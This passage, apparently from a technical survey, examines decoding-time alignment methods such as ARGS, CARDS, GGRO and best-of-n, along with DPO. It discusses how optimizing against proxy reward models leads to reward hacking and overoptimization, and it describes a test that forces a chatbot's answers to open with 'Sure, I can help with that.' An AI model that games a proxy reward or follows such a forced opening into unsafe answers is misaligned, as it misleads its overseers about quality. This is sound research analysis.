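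Xie and colleagues cut answers at random points and trained their reward models on the openings as well as the full answers. They left out pairs in which a second reward model scored the rejected answer's opening higher, and gave more weight to pairs in which that model's scores for the two openings were far apart. Their reward models' agreement with the final preference rose to about 65% at 50 tokens.

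The new reward model raised ARGS's win-tie rate by 0.7 points with the 3B model and 2.7 points with the 8B model. It raised the rate for best-of-64 by more, from 71.67% to 77.67% with the 3B model and from 70.33% to 75.00% with the 8B model. Best-of-n scores only finished answers, so better scoring of partial text can't explain that gain. The extra training on HH-RLHF may have brought the reward model's scores closer to GPT-4's judgments.

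### Waiting for the end of a segment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep an ordinary reward model but use it only where the text reaches a natural break. Their method, CARDS, finds these breaks with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about the next token:

H = −sum over tokens of p × log p

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For the five words that could follow "Treat the stain with", it is about 1.27. A language model's next-token entropy tends to be fairly low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new one. CARDS ends a segment when the entropy reaches a threshold, which was 3.0 for LLaMA-7B, so the segment in the wine-stain example would continue.

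CARDS then scores the answer so far, including the new segment, and accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((reward − target) / β))

CARDS always keeps a segment whose reward meets the target. With β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, it has a 37% chance of keeping a segment that falls 0.7 points short. When it rejects a segment, it samples another. The target rises as the answer gets longer, because longer text tends to score higher.

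The group found that the scores of these segments predicted the finished answer's score well. GPT-4 and Claude 3 both gave slightly higher marks when segments ended at periods rather than at breaks chosen by entropy, but using periods took about 55% more runs of the language model.

Scoring segments instead of tokens also saves a lot of computation. In Li and colleagues' test with LLaMA-7B, ARGS considered 40 candidates per token and ran the reward model 5,120 times per answer, while CARDS ran it about 39 times. CARDS ran the language model more often because it discarded some segments, but it generated 100 answers in 76 minutes, compared with 239 minutes for ARGS.

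CARDS reached a mean reward of 8.30, compared with 7.85 for ARGS and 5.80 for the untreated model. Its lead over ARGS is weak evidence of better quality because Li and colleagues deliberately set CARDS's final reward target slightly above ARGS's score. GPT-4's ratings are better evidence, averaging 6.28 out of 10 for CARDS, 5.82 for ARGS and 5.26 for the untreated model.

### When another reward model gives the scores

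Li and colleagues also used each reward model to score answers guided by the other. They caution that scores from different reward models may not be informative, because the models' preferences vary slightly. The numbers in the last two columns below therefore can't be compared across columns, but they can be compared within a column for the same language model.

| Language model | Decoding | Score from the guiding reward model | Score from the other reward model |
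|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Untreated | 5.80 | 1.58 |
| LLaMA-7B | ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA-7B | CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 |
| Mistral-7B | Untreated | 5.05 | 6.05 |
| Mistral-7B | ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 |
| Mistral-7B | CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 |

With LLaMA-7B, both methods scored higher on both reward models, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from one reward model's quirks. The Mistral-7B results are more worrying. CARDS scored 7.44 points higher on the reward model that guided it but only 0.09 higher on the other. ARGS scored 3.80 higher on the guiding model and 4.00 lower on the other, which seems too large a gap to be a slight difference in preference.

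The LLM judges' scores don't show which reward model scored ARGS more accurately. GPT-4's average score for Mistral-7B rose from 7.05 to 7.57 with ARGS, but Claude 3's barely changed, from 7.89 to 7.92. The reward model that marked down ARGS's answers may have been poor at judging Mistral's text, or the guiding model may have steered ARGS toward worse answers. Human votes on the same answers could show which explanation is correct. Without the second reward model's scores, the rise from 5.05 to 8.85 would have looked like a success.

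### A 2026 comparison judged by Gemini

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested ARGS and its successors with a stronger chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The paper's own method, GGRO, also uses entropy to divide the answer into segments. After writing a segment, GGRO computes the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if the segment began with a different token. It uses this estimate to pick a new first token, and the language model rewrites the segment from there. After eight attempts, GGRO keeps the version with the highest reward.

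Best-of-n can only select from answers the language model generates. GGRO can start a segment with a word the model would rarely generate, so it could in principle find good answers that best-of-n would miss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro compared GGRO's answers with each other method's on 150 HH-RLHF prompts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Opponent | GGRO wins | Ties | GGRO loses |
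|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 86 (57.3%) | 19 (12.7%) | 45 (30.0%) |
| ARGS | 78 (52.0%) | 18 (12.0%) | 54 (36.0%) |
| Best-of-64 | 68 (45.3%) | 15 (10.0%) | 67 (44.7%) |

GGRO's lead over the untreated model is too large to be due to chance. Against best-of-64, it won 68 comparisons and lost 67. The win-tie rates were 55.3% for GGRO and 54.7% for best-of-64, both above half because ties count for both methods.

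Lin and Zhang say that GGRO "slightly but reliably" outperforms sampling-intensive methods such as best-of-n on helpfulness with the 8B model. They cite average scores of 8.75 out of 10 for GGRO and 8.67 for best-of-64. They repeated several other experiments with four random seeds but report only one result for HH-RLHF, and a lead of one prompt in 150 doesn't support "reliably". GGRO was also slower here, taking 252 minutes for 100 answers compared with 201 for best-of-64.

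ARGS raised this chatbot's average Gemini score only slightly, from 8.03 to 8.12, while CARDS raised it to 8.41. Token-by-token search may help less when the underlying model already writes good answers.

The case for GGRO is much stronger on harmful requests. In one test, Lin and Zhang made the chatbot begin each answer with "Sure, I can help with that." Without either method, it gave unsafe answers to 54.0% of the requests, compared with 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. Safe continuations are probably rare after this opening, so drawing more samples helps less than steering the text. Ordinary HH-RLHF prompts seldom create this situation.

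### How well LLM judges agree with people

Khanov and colleagues justify using GPT-4 by citing Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that its judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time. Agreement has been lower on HH-RLHF. When researchers had GPT-4 relabel the helpfulness pairs, agreement fell to 55% on the online tranche.

A judge's random errors, like random labeling errors, pull the win rate toward 50%. Suppose people would prefer method B on 60% of prompts. A judge that agrees with them 80% of the time would choose B on 56% of prompts, and one that agrees with them 55% of the time would choose B on only 51%.

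People and LLM judges can also differ in how often they see no difference. Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with ARGS using both kinds of judge on UltraFeedback, another set of chat prompts:

| Judge | PARGS wins | Ties | ARGS wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| People (20 evaluations) | 45% | 50% | 5% |

GPT-4 and the human evaluators both favor PARGS, but its win-tie rate is 65% with GPT-4 and 95% with people. Some of the difference may come from the scoring scales, since GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10 and people from 1 to 5, and a coarser scale produces more ties. With only 20 human evaluations, chance could also explain much of it.

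### The order of the answers

An LLM judge may favor an answer because of its position. Suppose it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the experimenters always put their own method first, that method will appear to win 60% of comparisons.

Khanov et al. and Rashid et al. randomized the order, which removes this advantage on average but leaves some extra noise. A stricter correction is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of judgments and turns many close decisions into ties, which raises both methods' win-tie rates.

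Lin and Zhang don't mention randomizing or swapping the order of the answers. They tell Gemini in the prompt not to let the order affect its judgment, but that doesn't guarantee it won't. Position bias is unlikely to explain a lead of 86 to 45, but it could easily explain one of 68 to 67.

### Longer answers

Length is a more serious problem because the reward model and the LLM judge may both score longer answers higher. Li and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher on their reward models. The judging instructions in the ARGS, PARGS, CARDS and GGRO studies also tell the judge to consider the "level of detail". A decoding method that merely makes answers longer could therefore raise both the reward score and the win rate, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation that the answers had improved.

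In ARGS, a reward model's preference for longer answers probably matters mainly when one candidate token would end the answer, because the model can then score a token that continues it higher. The preference doesn't favor one word over another, since every candidate at a given step adds a single token.

The sample answers in Khanov and colleagues' paper show both the benefit and the danger of ARGS. In one example, a user who wants job interview advice has already listed the jobs they are considering. Greedy decoding produces the question "What kind of work would you like to do?" ARGS produces a longer and plainly better answer, with advice to practice answers, dress professionally and bring a résumé. In another example, a user asks about winter gloves, and the ARGS answer recommends leather ones and then describes them as durable three times. The paper reports how varied and relevant the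 answers were, but not how long.

The simplest check is to report the average length of each method's answers and compare win rates on pairs of similar length. Suppose method B wins 70 of 100 comparisons, including 60 of the 80 in which its answer is longer but only 10 of the 20 in which the lengths are about equal. Length may then explain its whole lead.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, makes a similar correction with a statistical model. It estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts the win rate if both answers were equally long. Li and colleagues report this length-controlled rate for Mistral-7B against GPT-4. ARGS raised the ordinary win rate from 2.59% to 3.00%, but the length-controlled rate only from 5.88% to 5.90%. CARDS raised them to 3.45% and 6.77%. ARGS's gain in the ordinary rate may have come from answer length, but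 differences this small could also be due to chance.

Controlling for length can also remove real improvements. The interview advice is better than the question partly because it has more content, so a correction that treats all extra length as bias would understate the improvement from ARGS.

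## Best-of-n and the point where a higher score stops helping

Length is one of many features that a reward model can overrate, and the more strongly a decoder selects for a high score, the more it favors such features. Best-of-n is the simplest method for studying this, because a single number, n, sets how strongly it selects. Raising n never lowers the expected reward score. In experiments that also measured quality, the answers improved at first as n grew, but with a large enough n they often got worse while the score kept rising.

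### What the selection guarantees

Suppose a chatbot generates 20 answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward score, and then generates a 21st answer for comparison. All 21 come from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, each has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. The kept answer therefore outscores the new one with probability 20/21, or about 95%. With n answers instead of 20, the probability is n / (n + 1).

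Best-of-n sampling raises the average score under any reward model, even one that assigns scores at random. People comparing the random scorer's picks with fresh answers would prefer the picks only half the time. If the same reward model both selects and judges the answers, best-of-20 wins 95% of comparisons with fresh answers, regardless of which answers people prefer.

The KL divergence between best-of-n and plain sampling also has a simple formula, in which log is the natural logarithm:

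KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

For n = 20, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.00 − 0.95 = 2.05. The derivation replaces each answer's score with its percentile u among all the answers the policy could write, on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n × u^(n − 1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula. The factor never exceeds n, so best-of-20 can't make any answer more than 20 times as likely as before.

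The formula is exact if no two answers tie and no single answer has a noticeable share of the probability. Otherwise it gives an upper limit on the divergence. The wine-stain example has only five possible answers, so for n = 4 the formula gives 0.64, while the true divergence is 0.52. A policy that always wrote the same answer would have a divergence of zero for any n. Long chatbot answers rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should be close for them.

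### A large reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality stops rising takes many quality measurements, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

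They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score of its answers. The prompts were general instructions, not HH-RLHF conversations.

Two formulas fit the results. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. The researchers estimated both from the data separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy's size and training data. A gain of zero is the starting policy's average gold score, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

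For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. The table shows the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| n | KL divergence | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.31 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 0.00 |

In this example best-of-4 and best-of-64 produce answers of about the same quality, although the answers from best-of-64 have much higher proxy scores.

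Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is stronger support than a good fit to the data used to choose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable for small amounts of training. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably doesn't hold there.

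Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on HH-RLHF prompts in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, to train a policy to raise the average of a helpfulness and a harmlessness score, and its divergence was 336. When they instead chose the complete answer with the highest average from 16 samples, the divergence was at most 3, yet the lower of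 the two scores was nearly as high, at 0.71 compared with 0.78 for GRPO.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n and PPO looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though PPO reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

### Why quality rises and then falls

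Some of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy score equals quality plus an independent random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to have large positive errors. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the share of a score gain that is real is

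variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, a 1-point gain in score brings half a point of quality.

Noise of this kind shrinks a gain but can't turn it into a loss. For quality to fall, the reward model usually has to be systematically wrong about extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might learn that longer is always better. Strong selection would then favor answers longer than any reader wants. The researchers expect such failures to cause most of the decline, and so to account for most of β.

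They also tracked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n grew. At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

Scores for a single prompt vary much more than the average over many prompts. But the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Their results also may not carry over to human judges, because reward models tend to make similar errors.

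### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but didn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Under their rule, the highest gold gain that optimization can reach grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

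The rule comes from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In that model, no policy can gain more than

σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. The expected best of N draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of 2 log N.

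To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M. These results clearly rule out growth with the square root of M for this proxy, but they barely separate the other two formulas. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fit significantly better than log M.

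By this rule, returns diminish quickly. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons arrives by about 10,000.

The rule also suggests that K should grow in proportion to log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, a safe n depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. A developer who copies n = 64 from a project with 300,000 comparisons may go past the peak with a reward model trained on 5,000.

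Aouad and colleagues added one new prompt for every 300 comparisons they added, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. They also didn't test the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Signs of overoptimization on HH-RLHF prompts

The gold-model experiments used reward models as judges. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead used GPT-4 to look for the same pattern on HH-RLHF prompts. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who audited the dataset's labels. They applied ARGS, which adds a weighted reward to each candidate token's log-probability, to the language model Qwen3-8B. They tried weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers to 300 prompts with the model's answers without ARGS.

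No problem appeared at a weight of 0.5. At higher weights the average reward rose, but the win-tie rate fell below 40%, which means ARGS lost more than 60% of the comparisons, regardless of how many of the others were ties. A developer looking only at the reward score would have chosen the higher weight and made the chatbot worse, at least in GPT-4's judgment.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues drew ten answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three reward models. UltraRM agreed with Skywork-Llama on the best answer for 35.7% of prompts and with Skywork-Qwen for 19.7%. Random rankings would agree 10% of the time. Switching from UltraRM to either of the others would therefore usually change the answer that best-of-10 returns.

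Son and colleagues tested best-of-n, which they call best-of-K, on 1,024 HH-RLHF prompts. They generated answers with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and chose among them using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o then graded each answer on both, and the lower grade determined whether it beat an ordinary answer. The table gives the win rates.

| Score used to choose the answer | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
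|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Lower of the two scores | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Average of the two scores | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

The win rates in the top two rows end 1.6 points below their peaks. Son and colleagues attribute the drops to overoptimization of the harmlessness reward model, which is built on the old and fairly small GPT-2 large. That explanation is plausible, but chance could easily have produced both drops, since each amounts to about 16 prompts and the standard error of each win rate is also about 1.6 points.

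Selecting for harmlessness raises the expected harmlessness score with every increase in K, but the win rate was no higher at K = 16 than at K = 2. Selecting for helpfulness raised the win rate by 3.6 points over the same range.

### Limiting the reward

One remedy is to cap the reward, so that a very high score counts no more than a moderately high one. Suppose two candidate tokens have rewards of 3 and 9. With a cap of 2, both count as 2, and the choice between them depends only on the language model's probabilities. The cap prevents an extreme reward from outweighing a very low probability.

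In Wang and colleagues' ARGS test, caps of 2 and 5 lowered the reward score but gave higher win-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the larger weights. With a cap of 2, the researchers saw no reward hacking at any weight they tried.

A cap also discards information, because a good answer and an excellent one get the same score if both exceed it. On a set of questions from Reddit, a simple cap slightly raised the average reward of ARGS, from 3.26 to 3.29, but lowered the average reward of a method guided by a value model, from 3.10 to 2.96.

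Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best bounded reward for a policy with a KL penalty. They proved that it gives the full bonus to answers above a prompt-specific threshold and nothing to those below. In practice, they replaced the sudden jump with a smooth S-shaped curve.

On HH-RLHF prompts, this shaped reward raised the average original reward of ARGS from 3.23 to 3.33 with Qwen3-8B and from 1.87 to 2.04 with Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 judged the shaped version better than or tied with ordinary ARGS in 66.7% of comparisons with Qwen and 59.3% with Llama. If 15% of the 300 comparisons were ties, the upper end of what Rashid and colleagues saw on similar prompts, the shaped version won 155 to 100 with Qwen and 133 to 122 with Llama. The Qwen result is good evidence of an improvement, but the Llama result could be due to chance. Both comparisons were fair because the researchers had set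 the weight for ordinary ARGS just below the point where reward hacking began.

### Stopping at the right n

Another remedy is to keep the reward unchanged and select less aggressively, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the hacking threshold, which they define as the setting beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising.

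HedgeTune can tune n directly or adjust a softer version of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks among the n drafts at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 1 and two drafts that score 1 and 0, it picks the better-scoring draft 73% of the time instead of always. Best-of-Poisson sets n to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

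Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging reduced reward hacking in their experiments with little extra computation. But HedgeTune needs true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of answers. For a chatbot, that means collecting human judgments or trusting a stronger reward model.

Finding the best n is simple if quality has a single peak as n grows. The paper states a theorem that quality has at most one peak or one trough for any bounded measure of true quality, but that seems too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 39% at n = 2, 3% at n = 30, 54% at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000. Such a reward model would be strange, and a single peak is a reasonable guess for most, but a decline between two values of n doesn't prove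 that every larger n is worse.

Finding the exact peak matters less than avoiding a large overshoot. On the invented curve above, the gold gain is 0.625 at n = 12 and 0.621 at n = 16. No affordable human study could detect that difference, and users wouldn't notice it. The smaller n also uses less computation.

### Improving the reward model

Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) can also help. Suppose quality and error have equal variance, so half of any score gain is real. Averaging four reward models with independent errors divides the error variance by four, which raises the real share to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the real share is only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

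Reward models trained on the same labels probably share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Fresh comparisons can correct errors that every model in an ensemble shares, unless the people making them share those errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, and retraining the reward model before each one, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k if α and β stay constant. They derived this from their formula without running the experiment, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Still, it supports Anthropic's decision to collect new comparisons every week while training its 2022 assistant.

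### Average quality or win rate

Whether best-of-n is a good method depends partly on what the developer wants to maximize. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes an analysis by Huang and colleagues (2025), who measured success by average true reward. They assumed that the reward model's squared error is small on ordinary answers from the policy. They proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result, even with a well-chosen n, and that a more complicated version that penalizes unlikely answers does better.

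Sriraman and Block reach a different conclusion by measuring the win rate against the original policy. They argue that this suits chatbots better, because people usually compare answers and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They also replace squared error with the rate at which the reward model and the true preference disagree about pairs of ordinary answers. Doubling every reward changes the squared error but not the disagreement rate or the answer that best-of-n selects. Under these assumptions, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

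An invented example shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one answer in 1,000 is terrible, with a quality of −100. The reward model ranks the ordinary answers perfectly but ranks the terrible ones above them all.

| Method | Chance of a disaster | Win rate against a single draft | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
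| Single draft | 0.1% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Best-of-20 | 2.0% | 93% | −1.05 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 37% | −63 |

Best-of-20 looks excellent by win rate but terrible by average quality. The win rate doesn't reflect how bad a loss is, as in the earlier example of nine small gains and one large loss. The average is probably the better guide for a chatbot that might give dangerous medical advice, if someone can quantify the harm, but the win rate seems adequate for choosing between two polite summaries of an article.

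The win rate also collapses when n is large, which is why Sriraman and Block's result requires a well-chosen n. They propose a version of best-of-n with a different penalty on unlikely answers and prove that its win rate doesn't decay as n grows. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' version can do arbitrarily worse than theirs by this measure.

A simpler rule, picking one draft at random from the top 5% by score, shows why such a limit helps. When the chatbot draws many drafts, no answer becomes more than about 20 times as likely as before. The chance of a disaster stays near 2% whether there are 1,000 drafts or a million.

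These are theorems about what can happen, and ordinary best-of-n has done better in practice. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more complicated version, giving better results or needing fewer drafts.

### The same small gain at different points

When n is small, best-of-n rarely returns an answer that the reward model badly overrates. If the model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, best-of-4 returns such an answer at most 0.4% of the time. Among the other answers, a reward model that is better than chance will usually pick a better one, so score and quality tend to rise together at first.

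The same gain in proxy score can accompany a rise in the gold score at small n and a fall at larger n, so someone who sees only the proxy gain can't tell which occurred. Take the invented curve with α = 1 and β = 0.4, and suppose the proxy score rises by exactly as much as d. If a developer starts from best-of-4 and increases n until the proxy score is 0.04 higher, the gold score rises by about 0.014. If the developer starts from best-of-64, the same increase in proxy score lowers the gold score by about 0.018.

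This makes the tree-search result harder to interpret, because its gain of 0.04 came on top of PPO training against the same reward model. Higher scores probably still went with responses people preferred, since the policy had only 50 steps of PPO and the human votes leaned toward tree search, but the score alone isn't evidence of that.

To find where a higher score stops helping, researchers need to measure quality at several strengths of optimization. Best-of-n lets them do this with fairly little computation. After drawing 64 drafts per prompt and scoring them with both the reward model used for selection and a held-out one, they can calculate the expected held-out score for every n from 1 to 64 without generating more text. They can then ask people to compare the answers selected at a few of those values of n.

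In Anthropic's 2022 test of best-of-n, helpfulness ratings were still rising between n = 16 and n = 64. If quality has a single peak as n increases, that peak was above n = 16 for this reward model, so a small gain in score at a lower n was probably a real improvement.

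## Training methods against decoding methods on the same prompts

A developer can use human comparisons to train a policy's weights. Inference-time alignment instead leaves the weights unchanged and uses a reward model only while the chatbot generates text. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives best-of-n as the standard example.

Three experiments with Anthropic's dialogue data help show how to compare training and decoding methods fairly. When experimenters allowed every method the same KL divergence from the starting model, the best decoding methods beat the trained policies but needed several times as much computation per answer. Language models judged the answers in all three experiments.

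### Training on choices without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r / β), where r is the reward score and β is the penalty's weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this relation for the reward:

r = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant for each prompt

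Any policy is therefore the best one for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal what that reward is. The constant cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so putting this reward into the usual loss for a reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β × (log ratio of chosen answer − log ratio of rejected answer))

Each log ratio compares the policy's probability for the whole answer with the reference model's, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

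At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the paper's default, the log ratios must differ by 10 for the policy's implied reward gap to reach 1 point. If that difference came entirely from raising the probability of a 50-token chosen answer, each token would become about 1.22 times as likely on average.

DPO also draws no new answers during training, which makes it much simpler than PPO.

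### DPO against best-of-128

For the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, then trained it further with DPO. For the decoding baseline, best-of-128, they sampled 128 answers from the model as it was before DPO and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on the same comparisons. They chose 128 because the baseline's win rate had stopped rising by that number of samples.

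GPT-4 compared each method's answer to a single-turn prompt with the dataset's preferred answer and chose the more helpful one. The paper plots how often each method won at several sampling temperatures but doesn't print the percentages. With each method at its best temperature, DPO did at least as well as best-of-128 and beat the dataset's preferred answers more than half the time. Its lead over those answers stayed fairly stable during training at different sampling temperatures.

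This is a good result for DPO, because it generates one answer per prompt where best-of-128 generates 128. It is weaker evidence that DPO's answers are better, because GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the dataset's answers, not with the other method's. Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results also favors whichever method has the noisier win rates. In addition, GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, although half of the dataset's purpose is harmlessness.

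The test doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO on dialogue either. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO chatbot but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. At temperature 0, which was PPO's best setting, DPO beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO beat them 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the model without any preference training, while DPO's performance declined much less.

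### GPT-4 against people

Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4's choices against those of human volunteers for the summaries but not the dialogues. They compared each method's summaries with PPO's at temperature 0. They gave GPT-4 two prompts, one simply asking which summary was better and the other also asking for concision.

| Method facing PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | Wins according to people | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
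|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO. The researchers found that this prompt made GPT-4 favor longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise prompt for their main summarization results. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

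The bottom row compares summaries from the same PPO weights at two temperatures. People chose the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. Temperature had a much larger effect here than the choice between DPO and PPO, so an experimenter who ran one method at temperature 0 and the other at temperature 1 could easily rank them in the wrong order.

### Scoring the beginning of an answer

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared decoders with trained policies more systematically in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. Their method, controlled decoding, trains a prefix scorer, a network that predicts the average reward score an unfinished answer would get if the untreated model completed it. PPO's value model makes a similar prediction, but for the policy that PPO is training.

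The researchers trained the scorer in two ways. In CD-FUDGE, which adapts an earlier method, the untreated model writes complete answers, and the final reward of each answer is the target for all of its prefixes. In CD-Q, the target for a prefix is the average of the scorer's predictions for every possible next token, weighted by the untreated model's probabilities. For a finished answer, the target is the real reward. In the wine-stain example, the CD-Q target for "Treat the stain with" would be −0.33, the mean score under plain sampling. The CD-FUDGE targets would be individual rewards such as 0 or −1, and the scorer would learn the same average from many samples. CD-Q can also train the scorer on answers that another model wrote.

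Mudgal and colleagues then used the scorer in two kinds of decoding. The tokenwise version is reward-guided decoding that uses the scorer's predictions as rewards. They prove that, with a perfect scorer, this gives the best tradeoff between reward and KL divergence for choices made one token at a time.

The blockwise version draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from the end of that block. It generates about as much text as best-of-K for the same K, but a user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for K complete answers. It also selects several times within one answer, so it can reach a high reward with a smaller K.

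In a test with length as the reward, blockwise decoding with K = 6 roughly matched best-of-50 in answer length and KL divergence, which shows how large that saving can be. The KL formula for best-of-n gives 0.96 for n = 6 and 2.93 for n = 50. The researchers' upper limit for blockwise decoding adds up the divergence of each block, so it would be 2.88 for three blocks with K = 6.

### The comparison at equal KL divergence

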